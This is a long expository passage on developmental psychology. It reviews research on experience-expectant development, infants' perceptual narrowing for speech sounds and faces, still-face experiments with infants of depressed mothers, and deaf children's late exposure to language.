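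The simplest defence of the distinction is that experimenters need some way to describe what happens when they withhold a factor. Chicks and ducklings are good subjects because they can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so researchers can control nearly everything the birds see and hear. *Origins of Knowledge* contrasts them with rodents, whose visual cortex does not mature normally in the dark, and with infant primates, which researchers cannot ethically deprive of light or company until testing. Lehrman's objection limits what these experiments prove, but they are still useful. Gottlieb made his own discovery with a deprivation experiment that was more thorough than usual.

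The results of such experiments can be described without the word "innate", though. For the orientation-tuned cells of newborn monkeys, it is enough to say that the cells form without pattern vision. Calling them innate either adds nothing or makes a claim about all other influences, which the experiment did not test.

### What "expected" takes for granted

The term "experience-expectant" avoids much of the trouble with dividing traits into innate and learned. It means that a trait depends on a particular input at a particular age. An experimenter can test this by removing the input, without estimating how much of the trait genes produced. The term does not specify what the input does. Gottlieb distinguishes experience that maintains something already present, experience that affects when it appears, and experience without which it would never appear. Experience maintains the orientation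 cells in newborn monkeys, and researchers describing any other expected input need to specify which of the three roles it plays.

The word "expected" also makes a claim about the past, which is harder to test because we would need to know what the young of a species reliably met, how far back to look, and how to describe it. Even if human infants have always had adults around them, the expected input might be a mother, several familiar adults, or anyone who responds when the baby makes a noise. These mostly occurred together, so we cannot separate them by studying the past, but experiments sometimes can. For example, experiments showed that the mallard embryo needs only a sound with certain features, not a hen, which could not have been learned by watching wild ducks.

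An animal can come to rely on something in its environment merely because it was always there, even if relying on it was never an advantage. Greenough and colleagues argued that such reliance is advantageous because genes need not specify details that experience can supply. But humans cannot make their own vitamin C, probably because our ancestors ate enough fruit that losing the ability did them no harm, and the resulting dependence on dietary vitamin C need never have been an advantage. A need for company or for a responsive caregiver could have arisen in the same way. To show that the brain is prepared for an input, and does not merely suffer without it, researchers need further evidence, such as surplus synapses that appear shortly before the input normally arrives, and that evidence is incomplete even for vision.

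For most purposes, whether a trait depends on an input matters more than whether natural selection produced that dependence. A child or animal that lacks an input it relies on will be harmed either way. The same caution applies to innate drives. Hunger or pleasure in approval can reasonably be called innate if this means only that the reward works before the learning it guides. The drive itself may still have needed input to develop, and it may not develop normally in surroundings the species has never met.

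## Laboratory studies of how infants tune to faces and speech

Because it would be unethical to keep babies from hearing speech or seeing faces, psychologists test infants on languages and kinds of faces they have not encountered. At about six months, infants can often distinguish foreign speech sounds, or individual monkeys, that they can no longer distinguish a few months later. Psychologists call this perceptual narrowing. Maurer and Werker (2014) compare it across language and faces, and note that it surprised scientists, who usually think of development as gaining abilities.

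### Testing a baby who cannot speak

In the simplest method, an experimenter repeats a sound or a picture until the baby loses interest, then changes it. If the baby looks longer after the change, it must have noticed it. In a version for faces, the baby sees one face for a while, then the same face next to a new one. Babies tend to look longer at whatever is new, so a preference for the new face means they recognise the old one. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because a baby may notice a difference but not be interested in it.

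The conditioned head turn procedure rewards a baby for noticing a change in a speech sound. Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, used it with infants from English-speaking homes. The baby sits on a parent's lap, facing an assistant who holds its attention with small toys, while a loudspeaker to one side repeats a syllable such as "ba". When the syllable changes to "da", a toy animal in a dark box near the loudspeaker lights up and moves. After a few rounds the baby learns to turn towards the box when it hears a change, and from then on the animal appears only if the baby turns within 4.5 seconds. The parent and the assistant listen to music on headphones so they cannot give hints.

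A baby passed by responding correctly to 8 out of 10 changes, with no more than two errors. It failed only if it missed that standard over 25 changes in the foreign sounds and also passed on "ba" and "da" both before and afterwards. The "ba" and "da" tests kept the experimenters from mistaking a bored or uncomfortable baby for one that could not hear the difference.

### Consonants that English does not separate

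Werker and Tees used two pairs of consonants, each of which English speakers usually hear as one sound. The Hindi pair is two "t"-like sounds, one made with the tongue further back. The other pair, two "k"-like sounds, comes from Thompson, an indigenous language of British Columbia. All five Thompson-speaking adults could tell the Thompson pair apart, but only three of ten English-speaking adults could. The table shows how many infants from English-speaking homes passed.

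| Age | Hindi pair | Thompson pair |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 | 8 of 14 |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These groups were small, and another 12 infants aged 10 to 12 months were left out of the analysis because they failed on "ba" and "da", partly because babies that age preferred going to the toy animal over turning to look at it. Werker and Tees therefore followed six especially cooperative infants over time. All six passed on both foreign pairs at 6 to 8 months, but none passed on either at 10 to 12 months, though they could still tell "ba" from "da".

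To check whether difficult distinctions simply get harder for every baby at that age, Werker and Tees looked for infants of 11 to 12 months from homes where people mainly spoke Hindi or Thompson. Only three completed the test, and all three quickly passed on the pair from their own language. Three babies would be thin support for this important control on their own, but Werker and Lalonde (1988), in *Cross-Language Speech Perception*, found the decline again with synthetic syllables, which let them control exactly how the sounds differed. *Facial affect and arousal as a complement to gaze measures*, a 2025 study, treats the effect as robust across languages.

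Calling the change a loss was probably too simple. Polka (2008) describes how the patterns became more varied as research expanded from a few consonants to vowels, tones and a wider range of languages. Infants also get better at their own language's sounds during the same months. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, connect the two changes by proposing that as the brain learns one language, it becomes committed to that language's acoustic patterns, which then interferes with hearing foreign sounds. On this account, the foreign distinctions fade because the native patterns displace them, much as a closed eye loses cortical territory to an open one. The account also fits the report in *Facial affect and arousal* that bilingual infants may take longer to settle on their categories, since they have two sets to learn.

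### Monkey faces and unfamiliar human faces

Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002), in *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?*, tested whether face perception follows the same course. Six-month-olds looked longer at a new face than at one they had just seen, whether the faces were human or monkey. Nine-month-olds and adults did so only for human faces. The team had already found brain-wave evidence that six-month-olds, but not adults, recognised monkeys they had seen before, even from a new angle.

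*Visual Phenotype Matching*, a study of how well people spot family resemblance in macaques, cites evidence that infants keep the ability to recognise individual monkeys if they repeatedly hear each animal called by its own name while looking at pictures of them. Seeing monkeys may therefore matter less than having a reason to tell them apart. Adults who work with primates also outperform other people at recognising macaques. Most of the experts in that study had worked with great apes, so skill at telling individuals apart seems to carry over from one kind of animal to another.

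Infants tune to differences among human faces in a similar way. Newborns look equally long at faces from their own racial group and from others, but by three months they prefer to look at faces from their own. From about six months they also begin to recognise individuals of their own race better than those of other races. Three-month-olds prefer faces of the same sex as their main caregiver, which suggests that familiarity explains these preferences. *Variations in face experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic affect infants’ preference* reports a natural experiment from Japan. From as early as five months, infants born during the pandemic, when many people around them wore masks, preferred a picture of their mother in a mask to one of a masked stranger.

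The monkey-face result has limits. *Perceptual Specialization and Configural Face Processing in Infancy* tested whether infants notice changes in the spacing of a face's features. Infants of five and nine months noticed these changes in upright faces but not in inverted faces or houses, and nine-month-olds noticed them equally well in monkey and human faces. Narrowing may therefore affect the ability to tell individuals apart but not the ability to notice how a face is arranged.

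### Mandarin from a person and Mandarin from a screen

Kuhl and colleagues wanted to know whether a little experience of a foreign language could reverse the decline, and what kind of experience was needed. They recruited 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes and assigned half to hear Mandarin and half to hear English. Each infant attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, about five hours in all. Four native speakers took turns leading the sessions. They sat about three feet from one to three infants, read to them for ten minutes and played with toys for fifteen. They used the high-pitched, exaggerated speech that adults use with babies, made frequent eye contact and called the infants by name.

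The infants were tested with a head-turn procedure on a pair of Mandarin consonants that English lacks. The ten who completed the Mandarin sessions scored 65.7 per cent and the eleven who completed the English sessions scored 56.7 per cent, where chance is 50. The Mandarin group scored well below adult Mandarin speakers, who are nearly perfect on this pair, but their score was statistically equivalent to that of infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Infants tested up to 12 days after the last session did no worse than those tested sooner.

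Kuhl and colleagues then repeated the Mandarin sessions with recordings of the same speakers and materials. They played a professionally made DVD to another 32 infants, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. The camera took the infant's point of view, so the speaker seemed to look straight at the baby. These infants heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 in the live sessions, and the consonants in the test made up a similar share of the syllables. Neither group did better on the test than the infants who had heard only English.

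Kuhl and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that hearing a language is sometimes not enough to learn its sounds. They assigned infants at random within each experiment, but they tested live and recorded Mandarin in separate experiments. Only 10 of 16 infants finished the live Mandarin sessions and their test, against 15 of 16 for video and 13 of 16 for sound, so the live group may have included a larger share of easy-going babies. The infants who heard live English dropped out at a similar rate and did not learn the Mandarin sounds, so selection alone cannot explain the result, though it could have widened the gap between the live and recorded groups.

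Kuhl and colleagues offered two main explanations. One is that a person holds a baby's attention better than a screen. Observers rated the infants in live sessions as more attentive, at 3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. But the video group paid more attention than the audio group without learning any more. The other explanation is that a live speaker shows what the words are about. The speakers often looked at the toy or picture they were naming, and infants of that age follow an adult's gaze. This could help them pick out words from continuous speech, and so the sounds within the words. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review of research on gaze and early language, notes that the two explanations are compatible, since a speaker's gaze may also raise attention. It finds the research on speech sounds too limited to settle much.

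Another possibility is contingent response, a prompt reaction that fits what the infant does. The DVD could imitate eye contact but could not react. The best evidence for this comes from older children learning words. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment that taught invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action, to children aged 24 to 30 months. Children learned the verbs from a person in the room or over live video chat, but not from a recording of the experimenter chatting with a different child. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development* likewise concludes that a responsive partner on a screen can overcome the usual disadvantage of learning from video. A screen therefore does not in itself prevent learning, at least by the age of two.

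Birds give more direct evidence about what a partner contributes. Kuhl and colleagues point out that white-crowned sparrows reject another species' song on tape but learn it from a live bird. Blindfolded zebra finches learn from a tutor they interact with by pecking and grooming. Yet young birds also learn songs that they play to themselves by pressing a key, without a tutor. Social contact may thus work partly by making the learner active, which something other than a companion could also do.

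Other kinds of narrowing can be reversed without a live partner. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* found that twelve-month-olds could regain the ability to tell monkeys apart by their voices. It also reviews studies in which infants of eight to ten months regained sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and twelve-month-olds became sensitive to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents went about their usual routine. The difference may be how hard the relevant feature is to find, and a partner probably helps most when the input is messy. Kuhl and colleagues noted that infants can learn speech categories from recordings when they hear only a few artificial syllables, whereas the Mandarin syllables were embedded in natural speech.

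### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Pascalis pointed out in Science News' *Baby Facial* that experience with faces begins at birth, so studies of human infants cannot show what the brain can do with faces before it has seen any. Two laboratories investigated this by raising monkeys without letting them see faces, and they reached conflicting conclusions.

Sugita (2008, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*) kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months. Before they had seen any faces, the monkeys preferred photographs of faces, both human and monkey, and could tell individuals of either species apart. Sugita then let them see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. They soon could tell apart only faces of the species they had seen, and had marked difficulty regaining the ability with the other species. Sugita concluded that monkeys have a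 broad ability to process faces without experience, and that the first faces they see narrow it.

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques hand-raised by carers who hid their faces behind welders' masks. The monkeys saw their carers' bodies and gloved hands, had moving furry surrogates and toys, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They were lively and later joined social groups normally. The researchers used brain scans to look for face patches, small areas of the inferotemporal cortex (a region that helps to identify objects) that respond more to faces than to other things. The four monkeys raised seeing faces had four or five patches, in the same places each time. In the face-deprived monkeys, the patches were weak, inconsistent or absent, but the areas for hands, bodies and scenes were in the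 usual places.

In 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys have to learn to look at faces. They also argued that Sugita's results are consistent with theirs, because the preference of Sugita's deprived monkeys for faces over objects was not statistically significant.

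Their criticism weakens Sugita's claim but does not refute it. A preference that misses significance in a small group of animals may still be real. The tests also differed. Sugita's monkeys chose between faces and objects, while the later ones chose between faces, which were new to them, and hands, which they had seen every day. Age may matter too. Arcaro and colleagues did not show their monkeys pictures with faces until they were 90 days old, but the review *Face processing in animal models* cites rhesus macaques that showed some coarse sensitivity to faces at three weeks old, though they had never seen one. It also reports that Japanese macaques, the species Sugita used, respond to faces of other species more readily than rhesus macaques do. A newborn may well start with a rough bias towards face-like patterns that fades if it sees no faces. Arcaro and colleagues considered this possibility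 but argued that such a predisposition would be weak and hard to distinguish from learning. As with the orientation cells of newborn monkeys, deprivation experiments alone cannot show whether the input builds the ability or maintains it.

Arcaro and Livingstone, in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024), accept that newborn primates prefer face-like images but explain face patches without an inborn template for faces. From birth, the visual cortex contains orderly maps of the visual field, and the parts that represent the centre of gaze favour small, curved shapes. Infants look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate those parts, which gradually specialise. Regions for written words also form in a consistent place, but only in people who can read, even though evolution cannot have prepared a region for text.

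Two human studies suggest that more of face perception is innate. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained adults who had been blind from birth to recognise faces that a device had turned into sound. Areas that respond to faces in sighted people came to respond preferentially to the trained faces, so these areas can specialise in faces without sight. Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023), in *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms*, studied Claudio, a man whose joint condition holds his head tilted so far back that he has mostly seen faces upside down relative to his own. If experience alone shaped face perception, he should have been better with inverted faces. He detected and matched upright and inverted faces about equally well, which suggests that an evolved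 bias towards upright faces offset his experience.

Both laboratories found that early exposure has lasting effects, and recent work on the face-deprived monkeys supports this. *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning* (Sharma and Livingstone, 2025) tested three of them two, three and five years after they began to see faces. Only the monkey with five years of exposure had lost its bias towards hands. In all three, cells in the inferotemporal cortex responded to a mixture of faces and hands and carried no significant information about a face's identity or expression. A later study by Sharma and colleagues found that such monkeys do develop a habit of looking at faces and some face-selective cells, but that their sensitivity to identity, expression and viewpoint stays impaired. Three animals is a small sample, but the pattern resembles the partial recovery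 of children after late cataract surgery.

### What is expected and what is recorded

These experiments help to separate the predictable parts of an infant's environment from the unpredictable ones. Nearly every infant will encounter faces and speech, but the particular faces and language vary, so the infant has to learn these from its surroundings. This distinction explains why the ability to tell speech sounds apart falls between Greenough and colleagues' two categories, experience-expectant and experience-dependent. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that language learning in the second half of the first year is experience-expectant, and that the expected input is language in a social setting.

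The division does not match the two categories exactly. A person can learn a new colleague's face at sixty. Which kinds of face and which speech sounds matter also depends on a person's surroundings, but the brain learns this most readily in infancy, and Sugita's monkeys had difficulty revising it after only a month of exposure. In narrowing, the brain thus learns information specific to the individual on a timetable shared by the species. Researchers still dispute whether speech has a true critical period, and *Phonetic perceptual reorganization across the first year of life* (2024), a retrospective on the work of Werker and Tees, reviews the research that questions it. Deaf children who have no accessible language in infancy provide a much more severe test.

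It is also unclear whether a single process narrows perception of both faces and speech. *Toward characterization of perceptual specialization for faces in Multiracial contexts* describes the timing in the two domains as overlapping but imperfectly correlated. Some evidence suggests a link. Six-month-olds learning Spanish could tell a woman saying "ba" from another woman saying "va", a distinction Spanish does not use, but eleven-month-olds could not. However, bilingual infants can stay flexible about speech sounds while narrowing to familiar faces as other infants do, as we would expect if perception in each domain depends on its own input.

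### Small groups from few societies

The classic findings on foreign consonants come from 10 to 14 infants at each age, and those on live Mandarin come from 10 infants. Groups this small can be enough to detect large effects but give poor estimates of their size. Larger collaborations have begun to test related claims. In one, 67 laboratories measured infants' preference for the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Even in that study, most of the infants lived in North America and Europe.

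Singh, Rajendra and Mazuka (2022), in *Diversity and representation in studies of infant perceptual narrowing*, question whether psychologists have tested a wide enough range of infants to present narrowing as universal. Any hearing child in a speaking community will hear speech, but the languages and faces infants encounter vary, and a standard account of when narrowing happens may describe only babies who hear one language and see mostly faces of one race. The claim that a live partner is needed is also open to question, because the infants in Kuhl's Mandarin experiment all came from American homes and heard speech aimed directly at them. Infants in some societies hear much less of such speech, and the experiment does not show how they learn their consonants.

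## Still-face experiments and studies of infants with depressed mothers

Kuhl's nine-month-olds learned Mandarin consonants from a person but not from a DVD, possibly because the DVD could not react to them. Psychologists have studied more directly what babies do when a partner stops reacting, mostly with the still-face procedure that Edward Tronick and colleagues published in 1978. Babies notice within a minute or two, and many stop smiling and look away. These experiments last only a few minutes, so they cannot show whether babies need a responsive partner to develop normally. Researchers have looked for evidence on that question in families where the mother is depressed, because mothers with depression tend to respond less to their babies over weeks or months.

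### Play, a still face, and play again

An adult, usually the mother, sits face to face with a baby in an infant seat. In the first phase she plays with the baby as she normally would, but without toys. Then she keeps looking at the baby with a blank face and does not speak, touch or react. In the last phase, called the reunion, she goes back to playing. Each phase lasted three minutes in the original experiment, though many later researchers have used shorter ones. Coders score the videos for how much the baby looks at the adult and for signs of positive feeling, such as smiling, and negative feeling, such as fussing or crying.

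The babies in the early experiments typically tried several times to get a response, then grew solemn, turned away and finally withdrew. Tronick and colleagues thought the mother was sending contradictory messages, because sitting face to face with her baby signalled that she was ready to interact while her blank expression signalled that she was not.

Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg (2009), in *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm*, reviewed more than 80 studies and pooled the results. During the still face, babies looked at the adult less and showed less positive and more negative feeling. The change appeared in boys and girls, in babies with and without known risks, and with long and short phases. It partly carried over into the reunion, when babies were still less happy and more upset than during the first play phase. Their looking mostly recovered, although babies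 of four to five months still looked less than at the start.

The still-face effect is dependable on average, but individual babies vary a great deal. Li, Woudstra and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of the Still-Face Paradigm on Infant Behavior*, tested four-month-olds from 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese families, once with the mother and once with the father. In both countries, and with both parents, smiling and looking fell on average during the still face and partly recovered afterwards. Smiling fell and recovered more sharply with mothers than with fathers. Dutch babies became more upset when the parent's face went still, but Chinese babies did not. On any one measure, only 5 to 23 per cent of babies went through the whole expected sequence, and about two thirds never fussed at all. This is partly because Li and colleagues rated each phase on a four-point scale, which misses small changes.

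### Separating a partner's responses from a partner's presence

When a mother freezes, her voice, movements and touch all stop at once, so her baby may be reacting to the loss of a lively face rather than a responsive one. Stack and Muir found in 1990 that babies reacted less to a still face if the adult kept touching them.

Murray and Trevarthen (1985) kept the mother's lively face and removed only her responses to the baby. Mothers and babies of 6 to 12 weeks saw and heard each other over closed-circuit television. After some live interaction, the experimenters replayed a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier. The babies saw the same smiles and heard the same voice, but the mother was no longer responding to what they did, and they became upset.

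Critics pointed out that the replay came second and that babies often get fussier as a session goes on. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, addressed this by returning to live interaction after the replay, without a visible break between the parts. Ten two-month-olds smiled and looked less during the replay and frowned more. When the mother was live again, seven of the ten became happier and the group looked at her more, which growing fussiness cannot explain. However, the sample was small, and the evidence that two-month-olds notice a replay is weaker than the evidence that they react to a still face.

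Henning and Striano, in *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, made a subtler change. Babies saw and heard their mothers on a screen with a one-second delay, while the mothers watched them live. Parents generally respond within one or two seconds, so the mothers' responses were slow but still fitted what the babies did. The 34 three-month-olds and 29 six-month-olds looked at the screen 58 per cent of the time when their mothers were live and 42 per cent when they were delayed. Smiling and vocalising did not change. The difference in looking was only just statistically significant at each age, so its size is uncertain. In a companion experiment, mothers who saw their babies a second late behaved much as usual.

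The video experiments suggest that young babies track whether a partner's behaviour fits their own, and that their reaction depends on how the behaviour fails to fit. Babies smiled less and frowned more when the responses stopped fitting altogether, but only paid less attention when the responses were merely late. The still face probably removes both contingent responses and everything else a lively adult provides, which may be why its effects are so reliable.

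### Newborns

If babies react to a still face from birth, they cannot have learned to do so through weeks of play with responsive adults. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes the effect as reliable from two months, but one laboratory has reported it much earlier. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tested 84 newborns in a Hungarian hospital. Their average age was just over a day, and the youngest was two hours old. An unfamiliar researcher led the three phases, each three minutes long, and repeated the procedure about a day later.

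| Average per minute | Play | Still face | Reunion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the adult, first session | 6.70 | 5.38 | 4.89 |
| Looks at the adult, second session | 6.46 | 5.13 | 6.26 |
| Bouts of crying, first session | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Bouts of crying, second session | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

In both sessions the babies looked less and cried more when the adult's face went still. They started looking again once the adult responded only in the second session. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the babies had learned from the first session that the adult would start responding again, which would require a newborn to remember the episode for a day. Other experiments have found that newborns can remember sounds for that long.

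The crying is harder to interpret because it kept rising after the adult started to respond again, as it would if the babies were simply getting tired. This study had no control group, but Nagy's earlier study included 33 control newborns who interacted for the same length of time without a still face, and they showed none of these changes. That is fairly good evidence against tiredness, but it does not show that newborns miss the adult's responses, because a silent, motionless adult is also less interesting to look at and the newborns did not see a replay.

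Two other teams reported no still-face effect in newborns. Bertin and Striano tested 18 babies, and Bigelow and Power followed 80 mothers and babies. The still face lasted only one minute in both studies, and Nagy and colleagues think newborns need longer to react. They also point out that both teams measured smiling, which newborns rarely do. In both studies, newborns looked less at the adult during the still face, though in the smaller study this was only a tendency. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether looking away alone counts as a still-face effect.

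In 28 of the families Bigelow and Power studied, mothers gave their babies extra skin-to-skin contact. The main result was that these babies showed the still-face effect at one month, while the others did not show it until three months. In Gottlieb's terms, the extra contact would be affecting when the response appears, since both groups eventually developed it.

### Münster and the Ecuadorian Andes

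Most still-face studies have involved Western families. Wefers, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022), in *Universality without uniformity*, compared babies from the German university city of Münster with babies from Indigenous Kichwa families in the northern Andes of Ecuador. They expected Münster parents to rely more on face-to-face play, and Kichwa parents, who often carry babies on their backs, to rely more on body contact. They therefore predicted that a still face would disturb the German babies more. In both places an unfamiliar local woman played with each baby face to face, without touching, and then went still.

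At three months the result was the opposite, with looking falling more among the Kichwa babies. Münster babies looked at the woman 56 per cent of the time during play and 38 per cent during the still face, while Kichwa babies went from 69 to 24 per cent. The standardised drop, which is the average drop divided by how much individual drops vary, was 1.00 in Münster and 1.78 in the Kichwa group. Both groups smiled less when the woman went still, by similar amounts. At four and a half months both groups reacted again, with no reliable difference between them.

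Wefers and colleagues suggest that intense face-to-face play was unusual for the Kichwa babies, so it held their attention while it lasted, and that the babies then returned to their usual habit of looking at faces less. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data. The failed prediction assumed that familiarity strengthens the reaction, whereas in the new explanation, novelty strengthens it.

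They also designed a test closer to what they took to be Kichwa babies' everyday experience. The woman touched and held the baby while keeping a neutral face and looking past it, then put it back in its seat and stopped touching it. Babies in both groups became more upset, but only the Kichwa babies also looked and smiled less, and they did so at both ages. These comparisons use only the first minute of contact, when the woman touched the baby in its seat, because her body hid the baby's face once she picked it up. In that minute the Münster babies looked at her only about a third of the time, perhaps because they did not recognise touch without eye contact as an invitation to interact.

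This suggests that babies in both places react when an adult breaks off contact, and that experience shapes which kinds of contact they find engaging, much as it tunes them to particular faces and speech sounds. But the groups may not have differed as much as the researchers assumed. When asked where their babies spent the day, only a third of the Kichwa mothers said mostly close to their bodies, and another third said mostly at a distance. The samples were also small, with 20 Münster babies and 24 Kichwa babies in the still-face test at three months.

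### Expecting a response and needing one

A baby that reacts to a still face expected a response in the everyday sense of anticipating one. Greenough and colleagues use "expect" to mean that development relies on an input. Neither kind of expectation implies the other. A kitten with one eye stitched shut will have poorer sight in that eye even if it does not notice that anything is missing. A baby may cry when its father takes away his keys, but it does not need keys to develop.

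Responsive partners would count as an expected input only if babies who went without them for a long time developed differently, with effects that outlasted the deprivation. A still face lasts only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show such effects. Mesman and colleagues found that babies who showed more positive and less negative feeling during the still face were more likely to be securely attached at age one, meaning roughly that they could use the parent as a source of comfort. Babies of more sensitive mothers also showed more positive feeling during the still face. But these are links between ordinary differences among families, and an easy-going temperament could produce some of them without any effect of care.

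Haley and Stansbury exposed babies of five to six months to the still face twice. By the second reunion, heart rate had fallen in babies whose mothers were highly responsive and had risen further in babies whose mothers were less responsive. The mothers' everyday behaviour may have taught the babies to recover, but calm babies may also be easier to respond to.

### Babies of depressed mothers in the still-face procedure

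Several studies have found that depressed mothers are less sensitive and more withdrawn with their babies than other mothers, and show more negative feeling. These differences provide a natural experiment on contingent response, but it is confounded because the withdrawal partly deprives babies of that response, while the negative feeling may do harm of its own. The deprivation is also much milder than the lack of individual care that some children in institutions experience.

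Researchers disagreed about how babies of depressed mothers would react to a still face. Tiffany Field argued that they would mind less because they were used to an unresponsive mother. She cited research on infant monkeys, which grow agitated under brief stress but passive under prolonged stress. In one of her experiments, mothers acted depressed instead of holding a still face, and the babies of mothers who really were depressed changed their behaviour very little. One team found three-month-olds of depressed mothers more upset than usual, another found this only in boys, and a third only where a parent had been depressed in the past. Three further studies found no difference.

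Graham, Blissett and colleagues (2018) combined seven studies in *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm* and found that babies of depressed mothers reacted to the still face much as other babies did. They smiled less, looked at the adult less and became more upset, and the changes from phase to phase were about as large as in other babies. The only difference was that they showed more positive feeling during the still-face phase.

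Graham and colleagues doubt Field's explanation, because babies who minded less should have been less upset, but these babies were as upset as the others. They suggest that a baby used to a withdrawn mother smiles more to win back her attention, or that smiling helps the baby manage its distress. They could not tell whether these babies would also smile more at an unresponsive stranger. If the babies smiled more only at their mothers, that would suggest a habit learned within that relationship.

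The difference may not be real. Graham and colleagues made 18 comparisons between the two groups of babies, nine of changes between phases and nine of levels within phases, and only this one was statistically significant, at the 1 per cent level. If the groups did not differ at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in six. The tests overlap, so that figure is rough. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the finding also fits poorly with their other results. The two groups showed similar positive feeling during the first play phase, and its fall from play to still face was statistically similar.

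Graham and colleagues found that babies of depressed mothers are no more upset than others, but their analysis is missing four eligible studies. Field's original data from 1984 no longer existed, one team could not be reached, and two declined to share. Those last three teams had all reported more negative feeling in babies of depressed mothers. Graham and colleagues saw no sign of bias in the seven studies they included, but that check cannot make up for the missing ones. The evidence on depression is still equivocal, as Mesman and colleagues had earlier called it.

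Even a well-established result from the still-face experiment would provide little evidence about development. The experiment measures how a baby copes with a lapse in attention. A baby could cope unusually at four months without any lasting consequence, or react normally and still have missed something that matters later.

### Following children for years

To detect lasting effects, researchers have to measure the same children again when they are older. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* (Grochowska and Kmita, 2025) reviews 30 studies that observed mothers with babies of up to eight months and also measured the children's functioning or development. Many of these studies involved healthy babies and ordinary differences in care, so they are more relevant to responsiveness than to depression.

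The longest studies followed children into adolescence. Ruth Feldman measured how closely 31 mothers and babies coordinated their behaviour at three and nine months. Closer coordination was associated with higher verbal intelligence in childhood and more capacity for empathy in adolescence. In another group of 36 families, adolescents were better adjusted if they and their mothers had been more responsive to each other over the years, and less well adjusted if their mothers had been insensitive or intrusive. Davis and colleagues followed 192 families in Irvine, California, and 126 in Turku, Finland. A child had less self-control if the sequence of the mother's looks, sounds and touches had been less predictable during the child's infancy. A mother could score as predictable on this measure without responding to her baby.

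The adolescents in Feldman's study lived with the same mothers throughout, so the results cannot show that responses in infancy mattered more than responses at age five or ten. Testing for a sensitive period would require families whose care changed at different ages, just as the vision researchers needed kittens whose eyes were closed at different ages. Grochowska and Kmita also found that the studies varied widely in how well they controlled for other influences on the child.

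Shared genes are the most obvious of these influences. A mother who is good at conversation may respond skilfully to her baby and also pass on genes that help the child to talk. Another study by Feldman and colleagues gives slight evidence that genes are not the whole explanation. Mothers' affectionate behaviour at one and six months predicted how well they and their children interacted at age three, but fathers' early behaviour did not predict how well they and their children interacted. Children get as many genes from their fathers, so a purely genetic link should have appeared for fathers too. However, with only 48 fathers, the study could easily have missed such a link, and fathers may behave less typically when researchers watch them with a young baby.

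The problem is worse for children of depressed mothers. The same genes may make both mother and child prone to depression. Poverty makes depression more likely and also affects children directly. Many mothers who are depressed after a birth become depressed again, so a difference found at age ten may reflect the mother's condition at that time. Depression often comes with anxiety or a personality disorder, and babies' still-face reactions also vary with those conditions. A baby who cries constantly may also contribute to its mother's depression. Graham and colleagues could not test whether severity, duration or other diagnoses mattered, because seven studies were too few.

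Other caregivers probably have the opposite effect. A father or grandmother who responds readily may supply what a depressed mother does not. A small average effect could then mean either that responses are unimportant or that few of the children went without them, and studies that record only the mother's behaviour cannot show which.

Children adopted at birth are not genetically related to the mother who raises them, so shared genes cannot explain a link between her depression and their development. Comparing children whose mothers were depressed only in the child's first year with children whose mothers became depressed later would help show whether timing matters, though mothers with long and short depressions may differ in other ways.

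Treatment trials can control for both genes and poverty. If researchers randomly assign depressed mothers to treatment or ordinary care, the two groups of children should be alike at the start, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment. But successful treatment for depression changes a mother's mood, energy, marriage and perhaps income, as well as her responses to the baby. Coaching mothers to notice and answer their babies' signals would test the effect of contingent response more directly, provided the researchers also measured whether the mothers' behaviour changed. If the children did no better, the help might have come too late, or the benefits might appear only at a later age, as the sleeper effect does in children treated for cataracts.

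## Deaf children who meet a first language late, and a language made by children

Research on deaf children comes closer to isolating a single missing input than research on babies of depressed mothers does. Most deaf children have hearing parents who feed, hold and play with them, but speak a language the children cannot hear and know no sign language. Some of these children reach school age, or even adolescence, with almost no language.

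### How a well-loved child can lack a language

More than 90 per cent of deaf children are born into hearing families. Nielson and Mayberry (2025), in *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*, note that these children often get speech therapy and hearing devices instead of sign language, and that this approach works for some but not all. Severe deafness distorts speech even when a device amplifies it. Lipreading adds little because many of the movements that produce speech are invisible (*The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language*).

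A sign language would solve the problem, since a deaf child can see it. Sign languages have their own vocabulary and grammar, and children whose deaf parents sign to them from birth reach the same milestones as hearing children learning to speak. Mayberry (2007), in *When timing is everything*, explains why so many deaf children miss this early exposure. Doctors detect deafness at widely varying ages. Services then usually focus on hearing and speech, and a child often has to fail at spoken language before anyone offers a signed one. Some families live far from a signing school, and many parents and teachers believe that signing means giving up on speech.

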